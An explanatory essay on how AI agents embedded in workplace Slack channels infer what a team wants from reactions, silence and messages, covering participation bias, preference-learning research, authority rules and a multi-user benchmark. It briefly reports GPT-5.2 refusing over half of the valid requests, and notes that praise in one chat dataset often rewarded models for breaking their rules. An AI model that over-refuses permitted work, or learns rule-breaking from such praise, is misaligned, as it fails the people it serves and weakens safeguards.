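# Inferring what a team wants from ambient workplace cues when coworkers disagree

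## Agents that share a channel with the whole team

An embedded agent is an AI agent that works in a team's shared channels and documents and serves several coworkers at once. "AI agent" here means a language model with tools, which can search files, write code and post messages as well as answer questions. A channel is a standing group conversation in a workplace chat service such as Slack, where people post messages, reply in threads and react with emoji. An agent in a channel reads many messages and reactions that weren't meant for it, and uses them to infer what the team wants, such as how long a report should be or who has to approve a release. When coworkers want different things, the agent's conclusions will fit some people's wishes better than others'. The evidence is also uneven, because some people post and react all day and others hardly at all.

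Several companies released agents of this kind in 2026. In June, Anthropic released Claude Tag, a version of its model Claude that works inside Slack. Slack Code followed in August. It puts coding agents from Anthropic, Cognition, GitHub and Vercel into dedicated channels where a whole team can watch and steer them, according to Nuñez's *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (2026). The coding company Cursor has since rebuilt its own agents for group use, and Google has run a field study of an agent inside real teams.

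### One agent, several principals

A principal is a person the agent acts for and whose wishes it gives weight to. An embedded agent has many principals, unlike a personal assistant, which has one. Anthropic sells both kinds. Its *How Claude Tag works* compares Claude Tag with two older products, Cowork and Claude Code, which use one person's credentials and show their work only to that person. In a channel, Claude Tag uses credentials that an administrator sets up for the team, and everyone there sees the result. Cat Wu, who runs product for Cowork and Claude Code, called the older tools "single-player" and the new one "multiplayer" (Nolan, *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee*, 2026).

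When a personal assistant guesses wrongly, the mistake affects the person who gave the cues, who can usually see the error and correct it. In a team, it can affect someone who gave no cue and doesn't know that the agent guessed. Better guessing doesn't remove the difficulty, because even an agent that read every member perfectly would have only one report to post for people who want different things.

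Not everyone in a channel is a principal, someone whose instructions the agent follows. A company can bar some of its staff from using Claude Tag. According to Anthropic, if they reply in a thread that a colleague started, Claude may read their replies as context but does not act on them. Those replies can still affect what the agent infers about the team.

### How Claude Tag learns

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), each channel has a single Claude that works with everyone there and builds up context as it follows the conversation, which gives it the "tacit knowledge" it needs for good work. Anyone can start a task by writing @Claude and a request, and others can redirect the task by replying in the thread.

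Anthropic illustrates the arrangement with a channel of nineteen people preparing a launch. At 9:02 Jordan asks what is still open. Claude reads fourteen threads and checks them against the launch plan. At 9:06 Sam, who did not start the task, tells Claude to add some vendor quotes, and Claude posts the finished summary two minutes later. Sam's request does Jordan no harm. But Sam could as easily have told Claude to leave the vendors out, since by Anthropic's account a running thread belongs to everyone in it. If someone has Claude post a summary of a thread in another channel, Claude adds a line naming the person it acted for, which is whoever last addressed it in the thread.

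What carries over from one task to the next is shared memory: notes the agent keeps for a whole channel or workspace and uses in later work for everyone there. Claude keeps these notes by channel, and Anthropic states outright that channel memory "isn't organized by person". The notes hold conventions, decisions and who owns what. They build up in three ways:

- A member tells Claude to remember something.
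- Claude saves facts unprompted while it works, for instance a decision the channel made.
- Claude goes back to the transcripts of earlier sessions when a member asks it to.

Claude keeps a second set of notes for the whole workspace. It can add to them only in public channels, but it consults them everywhere, including in private channels. So a convention it learned from data engineers can shape an answer it gives to analysts who never discussed it.

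Anyone in the channel can read Claude's notes, correct them or have Claude remove them. That is a real safeguard, but people can't object to a note unless they know it exists. Claude chooses what to keep, and Anthropic advises users to ask what it has saved, since there is no other way to find out. The openness also gives each member a good deal of power over the rest. One person's standing instruction goes into channel memory and, according to Anthropic, applies to everyone's threads. Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds* includes an example of a message that one member can send to stop Claude from speaking up unprompted anywhere in the channel.

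Anthropic gives channel instructions, a text field on the channel's settings page, precedence over memory. Any channel member who also belongs to the company's Claude organization can edit them, unless an administrator has restricted editing. An Owner, which is an administrative role, sets the rules that cover many channels at once, according to a table in Anthropic's *Good habits for working with Claude Tag*. A rule's rank therefore depends on where someone wrote it, and account settings, not job titles, determine who can write there. A director and a new hire have the same formal power over a channel's memory unless one of them also holds an administrative role. The model may still defer to the director on its own.

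Before an update in August, a small classifier looked at each new message alone and decided whether Claude should act. According to Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026), Claude now uses messages from across the channel, its memory and its standing instructions to choose one of four actions: answer briefly, open a thread and start work, pass the message to work already under way, or say nothing. Anthropic reports that Claude became roughly 30% better at judging when to respond. It grades these choices on criteria such as how useful the comment is, how confident Claude is, and whether a person would be better placed to reply. These criteria concern when to speak, and the announcement describes no procedure for deciding whose wishes to follow when two coworkers disagree.

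### Slackbot and Cursor

Slackbot, Slack's own assistant, also draws on channels and messages, but Slack says the assistant keeps a separate memory for each user. Once a week, Slackbot checks for new activity and saves what it finds as either a preference ("My writing style is concise") or a topic, which is a project or a detail of the user's role. Users can edit or remove entries, or turn off automatic saving.

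In a team of seven this gives seven memories, and two people who disagree about the tone of a report can each get the tone they prefer in their own drafts. The disagreement matters again only when someone has to produce a single version for the whole team. That may now happen more often. In June, Nolan contrasted Claude Tag with Slackbot because Slackbot was then a private assistant, but Slack has since announced at Dreamforce 2026 that Slackbot joins channels. Slack's marketing had already shifted towards teams. In *The AI that knows your work and organisation* (2026), Slack promises an assistant that learns "what your team actually did", including the decision somebody made in a channel last month.

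Cursor's *Multiplayer Agents Everywhere you Work* describes an agent that runs as whichever teammate is steering it. The agent uses that person's permissions, puts their name on the code changes and bills them for the usage. If it needs permission or guidance, it asks "the right person in the thread" and tells the channel what it is waiting for. This arrangement makes clear who is accountable for each step, but Cursor does not explain how the agent finds the right person when two teammates have given it opposite guidance.

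### The cues an agent can see

An explicit instruction is a request or rule addressed to the agent. An ambient cue is anything else a coworker does from which the agent infers what they want, such as an emoji reaction, a silence, a tone or an edit. Most of what happens in a channel is ambient, and nearly all of that is ambiguous. The table lists the main types and the uses Anthropic and Slack describe for them.

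| Cue | What the coworker may mean | Use that the companies describe |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Emoji reaction | Approval, thanks, or only "I have read this" | Claude Tag can skip items with a ✅ if a member tells it to; Slackbot can start a task when someone adds a reaction |
| Silence | Consent, objection, indifference or a day off | Claude Tag follows up on threads that went quiet without a resolution |
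| Tone and phrasing | Enthusiasm, irritation or habit | Slackbot saves a user's own style and preferred tone, for that user |
| Edit to a message | Second thoughts, or a typing error | Claude Tag receives the old and the new wording |
| Deleted reply | A change of mind | None: Claude Tag gets no notice and keeps the version it read |
| Unexplained change to the agent's draft | Dislike of one sentence, or of the whole approach | None in either company's account of memory |
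| How often someone speaks | Strong feeling, seniority or free time | None in either company's account of memory |
| What the team decides and routinely does | A settled way of working, or one person's habit | Claude Tag saves decisions and conventions; Slackbot draws on conversations and activity |

The emoji in the table are all used as filters or triggers that somebody set up. The ✅ rule comes from Anthropic's *Set up routines*, where a member writes it into the request for a recurring post. Neither company's account of memory mentions learning a preference from a thumbs-up or from the absence of one. Some of Claude Tag's replies have a thumbs-down button, and according to Anthropic, clicking it mutes Claude in that thread, but adding a 👎 emoji to the same reply does not.

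Emoji, silence and tone may affect what an agent records, even if nobody designed the product to work this way. The language model that reads a thread for its facts may also pick up the mood, and a note it saves unprompted could reflect that mood. Readers can't tell from the published descriptions how often this happens.

The agent also misses much of what the team says. Anthropic warns users that Claude doesn't see what people say aloud or only in direct messages to one another. It therefore can't distinguish someone who objected only over lunch from someone who didn't object. If someone mentions Claude partway through a thread, it gets a window of messages that may not include the whole exchange. It also stops reading a channel's top-level messages once about a hundred have arrived since it last posted or replied there, and starts again only when someone mentions it.

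### Instructions, preferences, norms and decisions

Suppose a team's agent has saved the line "status goes out daily". That line could record any of four things, and the agent should treat each differently.

The line could be an instruction, because somebody wrote "@Claude, post our status every morning". It could be a preference, which is what one person would rather have, whether or not they say so. Preferences vary in strength, so one coworker may badly want morning posts while another would only slightly rather not have them. The line could also describe a norm, a practice that members of a group follow and expect one another to follow, often without anyone having chosen it. If everybody has posted before ten o'clock for a year, and colleagues nudge anyone who forgets, the team has a norm. Or the line could record a decision, which is a choice made by people entitled to make it and which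 binds those who wanted something else.

Preferences, norms, decisions and instructions often differ. Teams keep up norms that most members privately dislike, and a decision can go against what the majority preferred and still be a good one. An instruction may be only one person's preference phrased as a rule. The most harmful way for an embedded agent to confuse these is probably to record a preference as a decision, since coworkers argue with preferences but tend to leave decisions alone. For example, an agent that sees a few warm reactions to a daily post and notes that "the team decided on daily posts" is treating a question as settled before anyone has noticed it was open.

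The products only partly separate these. Claude Tag's notes can hold conventions (roughly, norms), decisions, and any instructions members ask it to remember. Slackbot stores each preference under the person who holds it. Neither has an obvious place to record a disagreement, such as two people wanting daily posts and five preferring not to have them. Anthropic also recommends pruning notes regularly, because an entry from a few weeks ago may describe a convention the team has already dropped.

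### Seven people and a status report

The running example is a team of seven that must choose between daily status posts and a weekly digest. Its agent will write whichever the team wants. This is an ordinary choice, and Anthropic offers ready-made requests for both options, a summary every weekday at nine and a recap every Friday at three. Anyone in a channel can set up either one, and anyone can later edit it or turn it off.

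The director and one outspoken engineer want daily posts. The other five mildly prefer the digest. In numbers, where a higher value means that the format is worth more to the person:

| | Daily posts | Weekly digest |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| Director | 4 | 0 |
| Outspoken engineer | 4 | 0 |
| Each of the other five | 1 | 2 |

The agent sees ten cues in the channel but not these values. Three cues come from the director and five from the engineer, all favoring daily posts. The other two come from one of the remaining five people and favor the digest, while the last four people say nothing.

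An agent that counted each cue as one vote would find eight for daily posts and two for the digest, and might well report a clear consensus for daily posts. Yet five of the seven people prefer the digest. This is participation bias, the error that arises when people who give more cues count for more in the estimate of what the group wants. Here the engineer alone supplies half the cues, and four members supply none. The agent would be wrong about what most people prefer, though daily posts could still be the right choice, because the two people who want them care a good deal more than the five who don't, and one of the two runs the team.

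Four views compete over what the agent should do here.

- Learn from behaviour: the agent should infer wishes from what coworkers do, because people seldom spell out how they like to work and what they do carries information that no instruction contains.
- Follow authority: the agent should give most weight to whoever has the role and the responsibility to decide, which in this team means the director.
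- Count everyone: the agent should estimate what each of the seven wants, quiet members included, and then apply an aggregation rule, meaning a rule that turns several people's preferences into one choice, such as majority, highest total or least misery.
- Ask: the agent should put an open disagreement to the team, or apply a rule that the team has already agreed for such cases, and should not settle the matter by inference.

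## The case for learning from what coworkers do

Nobody on the team of seven has written down how long a status post should be, who should see it before it goes out, or whether it can include jokes. A new colleague would learn this by watching for a few weeks. People who favour learning from behaviour want an embedded agent to do the same, and convenience is only one of their reasons.

People often don't know what they want until they see a draft. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) describes preferences about detail, reasoning and layout as hard to specify in advance. Someone may never say that they like the derivation before the intuition, yet ask for the missing steps every time an assistant leaves them out. The wording of a request is a poor guide too, since someone who writes a terse request may not want a terse answer. A questionnaire on the agent's first day would miss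 much of this, because the team wouldn't know the answers yet.

Asking also takes time. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) study the feedback in people's ordinary replies because asking people for feedback directly can disrupt them. Kirby (2025) argues in *Conversation Is the Key to Unlocking Agentic Productivity*, an essay on Slack's website, that agents support work more smoothly the less they "need to ask". If an agent asks each of seven teammates ten questions a day and each answer takes a minute, the team spends 70 minutes a day answering, mostly about matters as small as bullet points.

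Watching coworkers also shows an agent what a team does, which can differ from what its members would say it does. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a paper about robots that learn what people want, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) observe that people "leak" this information all the time. If the shoes by the front door stand in a neat row, somebody in the house put them there and presumably likes them that way. Similarly, a folder of forty reports, each two pages long, suggests that the team wants two-page reports. And if the handbook lists Friday as the day for sending reports but everyone has sent them on Monday for a year, an agent that follows the handbook will probably send its report on the wrong day.

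The companies that sell these agents make the same case with more confidence. In Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge*, Slack's chief product officer, Jaime DeLanghe, recalls early research at Slack which found that workplace conversation piled up without turning into knowledge, and people kept repeating themselves. The argument is that no person could make sense of it all, but an agent can read it and reconstruct what a team decided and why. Anthropic says Claude's users no longer have to keep explaining things from scratch. Its *Tag Claude in Slack* adds that the longer Claude works in an organization, the better it understands how the organization thinks and makes decisions. These are sales claims rather than measurements, and research on how machines infer wishes from behaviour gives a better idea of what such an agent could learn and where it would go wrong.

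### From a cue to a belief

Jeon and colleagues treat anything a person does as a choice among the things they could have done. Their off-switch example shows the idea. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that stopping was better, in that person's eyes, than whatever it was about to do. They call this reward-rational implicit choice, and write it as a formula:

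$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta \cdot r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta \cdot r(\psi(c')))}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the person responds in a particular way. The symbols mean the following:

- $c$ is the response the person gave, such as a 👍.
- $C$ is the set of responses they could have given, including doing nothing. The agent usually has to guess this set, which is why the choice is "implicit".
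- $\psi$ (psi) is the grounding function. It translates a response into the outcome it stands for, such as "the daily posts continue".
- $r$ is the reward function, meaning how much the person values each outcome. This is what the agent is trying to learn.
- $\beta$ (beta) measures how closely the person's choices follow their values. At zero they respond at random, and at high values they almost always choose what they value most.

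The probability of a response is proportional to exp(β times its value). Dividing by the sum of these exponentials over every available response makes the probabilities add up to one.

The agent uses the formula backwards. It sees the response and works out which values would make that response likely. Suppose the director posts the first daily status and the engineer adds a 👍. Either the engineer agrees that the team should have daily posts, or the engineer only means "seen". Suppose also that people who agree leave a 👍 60% of the time, and people who only mean "seen" leave one 40% of the time. (The formula gives these rates if the only options are reacting and doing nothing, and β times the difference in value is about 0.4 for people who agree and −0.4 for the rest. Exp(0.4) is about 1.5, and 1.5 divided by 2.5 is 60%.) An agent that began with no opinion, at 50%, now calculates:

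$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.6$$

Its belief that the engineer agrees moves from 50% to 60%, a sensible response to weak evidence.

If the engineer adds a 👍 to five posts in a row, an agent that treats the reactions as independent multiplies the odds by 1.5 each time. The odds reach 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and the belief rises to about 88%. Jeon and colleagues combine signals by multiplying in this way, but they state that the signals must be independent given the person's values. An engineer who puts a 👍 under everything breaks that condition. If all five reactions come from one habit, the agent learns hardly more from them than from the first one alone, and its belief should stay near 60%.

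The damage is greater if the agent keeps a single estimate of what "the team" wants, because five reactions from one person then count as much as one reaction from each of five people. In the running example, eight cues favour daily posts and two favour the digest. If each cue is as strong as the 👍 above, the odds are 1.5⁶ to 1, so the agent is about 92% sure that the team wants daily posts. If it first reduced each person's cues to one, it would have two people for daily posts and one against, and would be only 60% sure. The engineer's wishes get extra weight only because the engineer left more cues, not because anyone decided they should matter more.

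These problems don't rule out inference. An agent can make more reasonable estimates by keeping a separate reward function $r$ for each person and discounting repeated cues. But Jeon and colleagues designed their model around one person's values. They note that most systems have several stakeholders, and they leave open how to combine those stakeholders' preferences ethically.

### How models read feedback in conversation

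Most cues in a channel are sentences. A feedback decoder is a model that uses a person's next message to infer whether the previous answer satisfied them. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) built an early one in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*. They reasoned that people show approval or annoyance in a fairly small range of ways, such as "great", "not again", or the same request in new words. An onlooker can recognise these signs without understanding the task, so a model might recognise them even when it is failing.

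The researchers tested this with a game. A person and a model both looked at ten abstract shapes, and the person had to describe three to five of them so that the model selected exactly those. After each round of games, an unmodified copy of the model read the transcripts and labelled each move based on the replies that followed it. In the most successful version, the researchers then retrained the playing model on the moves with positive labels. Its success rate rose from 31% to 82% over six rounds, and nobody was asked to rate anything. To check whether the players had just become better at describing shapes, the researchers also brought back the starting model for the last round. It succeeded in 33% of games, so better descriptions don't explain the improvement.

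The decoder's positive labels were reliable, with more than 90% going to moves that had drawn an approving or neutral reply. Negative labels helped much less, and the versions trained on both kinds did worse, perhaps because knowing that one move was wrong doesn't reveal which would have been right. The game also suits the method unusually well, because every round has a correct answer and every player wants the model to find it.

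Feedback is harder to identify in ordinary chat logs. Liu and colleagues annotated 109 conversations from two public collections and found feedback in more than half of the later user messages. Two annotators who labelled the same conversations didn't always agree on whether a message contained feedback. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.70, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers gave whole conversations to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A current model would probably do better, but it would still have to decide cases on which the human annotators disagreed.

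Training on this feedback gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either from scratch or using the complaint, and then trained smaller models on the rewrites. On a set of 80 short questions, Vicuna improved from 6.09 to 6.38 with rewrites from scratch and to 6.86 with rewrites that used the complaint. On longer and harder questions, Mistral scored 51.7 with rewrites from scratch and 31.8 with rewrites that used the complaint. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. That would be a serious problem for an embedded agent, which has to do both.

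In one of the two collections, many of the prompts that led to praise came from people who were trying to get a model to break its own rules and praised it when it did. An agent that repeats whatever earned praise will learn from those people too. This problem is separate from the effect that training on approval has on a model's honesty.

Newer methods get more out of each reply. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the labels altogether. Once the user has replied, the same model goes back over its own answer with the reply in view. For each token, meaning a word or piece of a word, it calculates

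$$A = \log \frac{p_{\text{with reply}}}{p_{\text{without reply}}}$$

where the two probabilities are the model's chances of writing that token when it does and doesn't know how the user replied. Training makes tokens with a positive $A$ more likely and those with a negative $A$ less likely. If a user asks for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Just" get strongly negative values. If the user changes the subject and asks for 27 times 4, the values stay close to zero and the model learns almost nothing, which is what one would want.

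Real conversations contain useful feedback, but it is sparse. After training on 14,000 of them, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on a benchmark of judged comparisons and from 83.9% to 85.0% on one of instruction-following. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on the judged comparisons, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard mathematics and coding. The conversations came from a curated collection that keeps only the logs with visible signs of feedback, about 3% of the original set. With a random sample of the same size, Qwen3-8B gained less on judged comparisons and instruction-following, and slipped slightly on mathematics and coding.

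Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, measured how thinly. A single reply may correct a fact, ask for a kitchen analogy and request an unrelated poem, and these call for different lessons. Their system splits each reply into parts and sorts the parts into three kinds:

- Fix: something any good answer to the original request needed, such as the correct fact.
- Spec: a refinement that suits this occasion, such as the analogy.
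- Null: something that gives no reliable direction for improving the answer, such as the poem.

Qwen3-8B sorted the parts of people's replies in real logs and classed 19% as fixes, 43% as refinements and 38% as giving no usable direction. So only about a fifth justified a general change in behaviour. The system learns fixes as defaults and trains a second component to decide when a refinement applies. On real logs, this raised the instruction-following score of another model, Ministral3-14B, by 3.8 percentage points. When Li and colleagues left out the examples that taught the second component to leave a good answer alone, the score fell from 69.7% to 57.6%. An embedded agent should therefore be careful about applying notes such as "keep it short" everywhere, because they may be right for the status report and wrong for the incident review.

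Li and colleagues also compared real people with simulated users, which are language models playing the part of a person. In the simulated logs, 97% of tasks came with relevant, specific and actionable feedback, compared with 50% in the real logs. Much of the research on learning individual tastes relies on simulated users, so its results probably overstate how well the method works.

Tone of voice and facial expression might help an agent that sits in on calls. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, used video of conversations that averaged 31 minutes, each rated for how good it had made the participant feel. They used the listener's expressions to work out which remarks had earned the rating, and the chatbot they trained this way improved on several measures of conversational quality. Voices were harder to interpret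 in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (Knierim, Jain and colleagues, 2024), where 14 people guided a character through a simple game using only the words "yes" and "no". Thirteen of them said "no" louder than "yes", but loudness tracked how good or bad the move was for only three, so an agent that took a raised voice for a strong preference would have misread most of the group.

### One cue, several wishes

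The main objection to learning from behaviour is that the same cue can reflect different wishes. When the engineer puts a 👍 under Tuesday's status post, the engineer may want daily posts, like how short this one is, or be thanking the director. In the formula's terms, the agent doesn't know $\psi$, the outcome that the 👍 stands for. It may not know $C$, the set of available choices, either. If nobody on the team would dare put a 👎 under the director's post, a 👍 is weaker evidence of approval than it would be among people who felt free to disapprove. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about the available choices can lead to a wrong estimate of what someone wants.

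How much someone writes is just as ambiguous. DeLanghe, who has good reason to like busy channels, says in the interview with Anthropic that a rise in messages may mean people are struggling to find things or make themselves understood.

Defenders of inference reply that an agent seldom has to read a cue alone. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) lists kinds of context that bear on feedback, including the person's background, the task and the surrounding conversation, and notes that systems trained on human feedback often ignore all of these. A language model in a workplace channel has at least the conversation. In an example from Anthropic, an engineer named Priya posts a theory about a bug and another, Devon, posts evidence. Neither asks for anything, and Claude would have no reason to act on either message alone, but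 it infers from the two together that both engineers would probably like the bug investigated, and starts an investigation.

One reaction with clear context can be more informative than several ambiguous ones. Suppose the director had asked, "Shall we keep doing these every day?" and the engineer had answered with a 👍. If 90% of people who agreed would respond that way, and 10% of those who didn't, this one reaction would raise the agent's belief that the engineer agrees from 50% to 90%. The five ambiguous reactions together raised it slightly less, even if we generously assume they were independent.

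Repetition also helps if the agent handles it properly. Wang and colleagues accept that any one reply may reflect the topic, a factual slip or a failed revision, but they expect these to vary between conversations while the person's taste stays the same. Their method takes the difference between the model's internal state when it wrote its first answer and its state when it answered again after the user's reply. It averages this difference over all of one user's conversations and adds the average to the model's internal state when that user asks something new.

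They tested this on new topics with 40 simulated users built from public LinkedIn profiles. Another model, which had read each user's profile, judged which answers that user would prefer. In the best version, Qwen3-8B's Elo rating, which is calculated from wins and losses as in chess, rose from 1364 to 1605. That gap corresponds to winning about four comparisons in five. Li and colleagues' finding about simulated feedback applies here, so the gain would probably be smaller with real coworkers.

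Averaging has an advantage over the multiplication in the 👍 example because more conversations make the estimate steadier without making it stronger. But averaging only removes what varies. If the engineer thanks everyone for everything, the thanks appear in every conversation, so averaging keeps them just as it would keep a real preference. To correct for that, the agent has to compare each person's reactions with their own habits. If the engineer reacts to nine posts in ten whatever they contain, the agent learns nothing from another 👍. Suppose a quiet colleague reacts to 10% of the posts they agree with and 1% of the others. One 👍 from that colleague moves the agent's belief from 50% to 91%. However, the agent needs many observations to learn someone's habits, and it has the fewest for the people whose rare reactions are most informative. Their silences might also be informative, if the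 agent could interpret them.

So the reply to the objection works well for a single person who gives plenty of feedback, but gets weaker as feedback becomes scarce. It also depends on the agent knowing whose taste it is learning. Wang and colleagues keep each user's feedback separate, but if an agent averaged over a channel's conversations, an engineer who took part in half of them would supply half of the result.

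Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a model on replies from a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers, then reversed the user's taste after 250 exchanges. The model soon reversed its behaviour too, which is the right response when one person has changed their mind. But if two coworkers with opposite tastes took turns replying to a shared agent, the training method would treat them like one person who kept changing their mind, and the agent would probably drift towards whoever had replied most in recent weeks. When the researchers introduced three compatible preferences one after another, the model learned each new one and kept the earlier ones. A shared agent could therefore learn that the director likes headings and the engineer likes links, and satisfy both in one report. It couldn't satisfy both if one wanted daily posts and the other wanted a weekly digest instead. Liu and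 colleagues acknowledge that users want different things, but leave to future work the question of whose preferences a model should follow.

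## The case for following roles and authority

An agent shared by two coworkers with opposite tastes needs some way to decide which of them to follow, or it may switch back and forth between them. Most organizations already assign authority for such decisions. One person approves releases, another signs off on spending, and a director runs the team. People who favour following authority want an embedded agent to use these arrangements instead of inferring its own from emoji and message counts.

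The best argument for deferring to the director is that the director answers for the result. If a weekly digest comes out too late to warn a client about a delay, the client will call the director, not the four people who said nothing in the channel. It seems fair that whoever takes that call should also choose the format. The director may also know something that never appears in the channel, such as a contract requirement for daily updates. Even a perfect estimate of all seven coworkers' preferences would miss that requirement.

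A clear order of authority also keeps coworkers from repeatedly undoing each other's changes. Anyone in a Claude Tag channel can change a recurring post, so the engineer could turn on the daily post every morning and a colleague could turn it off by lunch. If everyone knows whose decision it is, this stops, and even the people who are overruled can predict what the agent will do.

An authority rule also keeps the most talkative team member from gaining influence just by saying more, so the engineer's five cues get no extra weight for their number. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that without an explicit rule, models may favour assertive wording or whoever appears most often. The paper attributes this to training, because chat models mostly learn from conversations with one user, whose satisfaction defines success. When several people write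 to such a model, the software usually joins their messages into a single user's turn and marks in the text who wrote what.

### Authority over a subject is not seniority

Someone has authority over a subject when the organization has given them the right to decide it. Seniority is general standing, which comes from job title, grade or years of service. A payroll administrator three grades below the director may control who sees the salary file, and if the director asks the agent for it without the administrator's permission, the agent should refuse. A junior engineer on call may be entitled to stop a release that a vice-president wants out today.

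The arguments above support deferring to authority over a subject much better than they support deferring to seniority. The on-call engineer will be awake at three in the morning if the release fails, and probably knows more about the servers than the vice-president does. Seniority still matters when nobody owns a decision, because a senior person can often assign it to someone. That is a reason to let them assign it, but not much of a reason to copy their taste in everything.

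People with authority over a subject also give cues that aren't decisions. A director who adds a 👍 to a joke in a status post hasn't decided that status posts should contain jokes. An agent that gave extra weight to all of the director's reactions would mistake a passing mood for policy.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave, covers cases with several users. In the January 2026 version, an operator (the company or person who deploys Claude) can tell Claude how to prioritize different users and what authority each has, and Claude should generally adjust to this. A user may have authority in some areas but not in others. In Anthropic's example, one user is in charge of a project's design and another allocates resources. Anthropic compares these norms to those of complex human organizations.

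This is authority over a subject, and Claude depends on the operator to say who holds it. In Claude Tag, the natural place would be the channel instructions, where someone could write "Maya decides what goes into status reports". Otherwise, Claude has to guess from the conversation.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, settles conflicts mainly through a chain of command. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each policy and instruction gets an authority level, and that instructions come from sources including OpenAI, developers and users. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to those constraints. These levels rank kinds of source, so a director and an engineer who both write to an agent as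 users are on the same level. The developer's instructions could distinguish them, for example by specifying that the director chooses the reporting format.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. A new part of the Spec covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's picture of what people want. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed rules on style so that style can follow users' preferences more closely. This is simple enough with one user, but in a shared channel the model also needs to know whose preferences to follow. Cornelißen also quotes OpenAI's warning that its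 models in production "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so the document is a better guide to OpenAI's aims than to what a given model will do.

### Weights and precedence

Yang and colleagues turn the problem into a formula. In slightly simplified notation, the agent should pick the permitted action $a$ that makes this sum as large as possible:

$$w_1 U_1(a) + w_2 U_2(a) + \dots + w_N U_N(a)$$

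- $a$ is an action, such as publishing a daily post. The organization's policy determines which actions are permitted.
- $N$ is the number of people the agent serves.
- $U_i$ is the utility of person $i$, meaning how well the action serves them. It also depends on their private context and on their role and authority.
- $w_i$ is the weight that person's utility gets. It is zero or more, and someone outside the agent sets it.

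So the agent first discards any action the policy forbids, then picks the remaining action with the highest weighted total. The policy can forbid an action for two reasons. Under a precedence rule, when two requests conflict, the agent can't serve the person with less authority if that means failing the person with more. Under an access rule, it may reveal private information only to people the policy authorizes.

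A large weight and a precedence rule can give different answers. Suppose the company has put a project coordinator in charge of status reports, and the coordinator is one of the five people who mildly prefer the digest, at 2 points against 1. If the coordinator has a weight of $w$ and everyone else has a weight of 1, daily posts score $12 + w$ and the digest scores $8 + 2w$, so the digest wins only if $w$ is above 4. With a weight of 3, daily posts would win by 15 to 14 because the director and the engineer care so much. Under a precedence rule, the agent writes the digest because the coordinator prefers it, regardless of how much anyone cares.

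In the benchmark's instruction task, the higher rank always wins. Yang and colleagues call these weights lexicographic, as in alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. A weighted sum alone would guarantee this result only if the coordinator's weight were very large. Six colleagues with preferences of up to 4 points each could outvote the coordinator's one-point preference at any weight below 24.

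Precedence applies only where requests conflict. If the coordinator wants a weekly digest and the engineer wants links to the code, the agent should produce a digest with links. Many requests in a team are compatible, so the view is less harsh than it sounds.

Yang and colleagues use rank only for some tasks. When the model guards a confidential file, they give it a list of who may see the file, and a vice-president who isn't on the list gets no access. When it schedules a meeting, everyone has equal weight, provided that the required people can attend.

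### How well models follow a stated order

The researchers built these three tasks into a benchmark, Muses-Bench, and tested 26 models on it. In the instruction task, between 2 and 10 invented coworkers send requests to one agent. Each has a job title and an authority level from 1 to 10, with interns at 1, managers at 6 and chief executives at the top. In one case, a chief executive wants the company to halt new model development and announce the halt, while an engineer wants to continue development and post updates to a personal blog.

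Yang and colleagues score selection and execution separately. For selection, the model lists the requests it would accept in each of 304 scenarios, and gets an $F_1$ score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{valid requests accepted}}{\text{all requests accepted} + \text{all valid requests}}$$

Suppose five requests are valid, and a model accepts three of them plus one it should have refused. Its score is 6 divided by 9, or about 67%. Wrongly obeying someone and wrongly refusing someone both lower the score.

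For execution, the model must write the actual responses in 1,298 further scenarios. The requests contain conditions that a program can check, such as a 100-word limit on a report. Execution accuracy is the share of applicable conditions the model meets.

Gemini-3-Pro did best on both measures, with 97.3% on selection and 93.4% on execution, followed by Claude-Sonnet-5 with 96.9% and 93.1%. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5% on selection, but its successor GPT-5.2 scored only 57.1% because it left out more than half of the requests it should have accepted. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 96.9%.

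Nearly every model executed requests less accurately when they conflicted:

| Model | Selection | Execution when requests agree | Execution when requests conflict |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9% | 94.2% | 86.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0% | 94.2% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 69.5% | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 83.1% | 86% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.1% | 64% | 50% |

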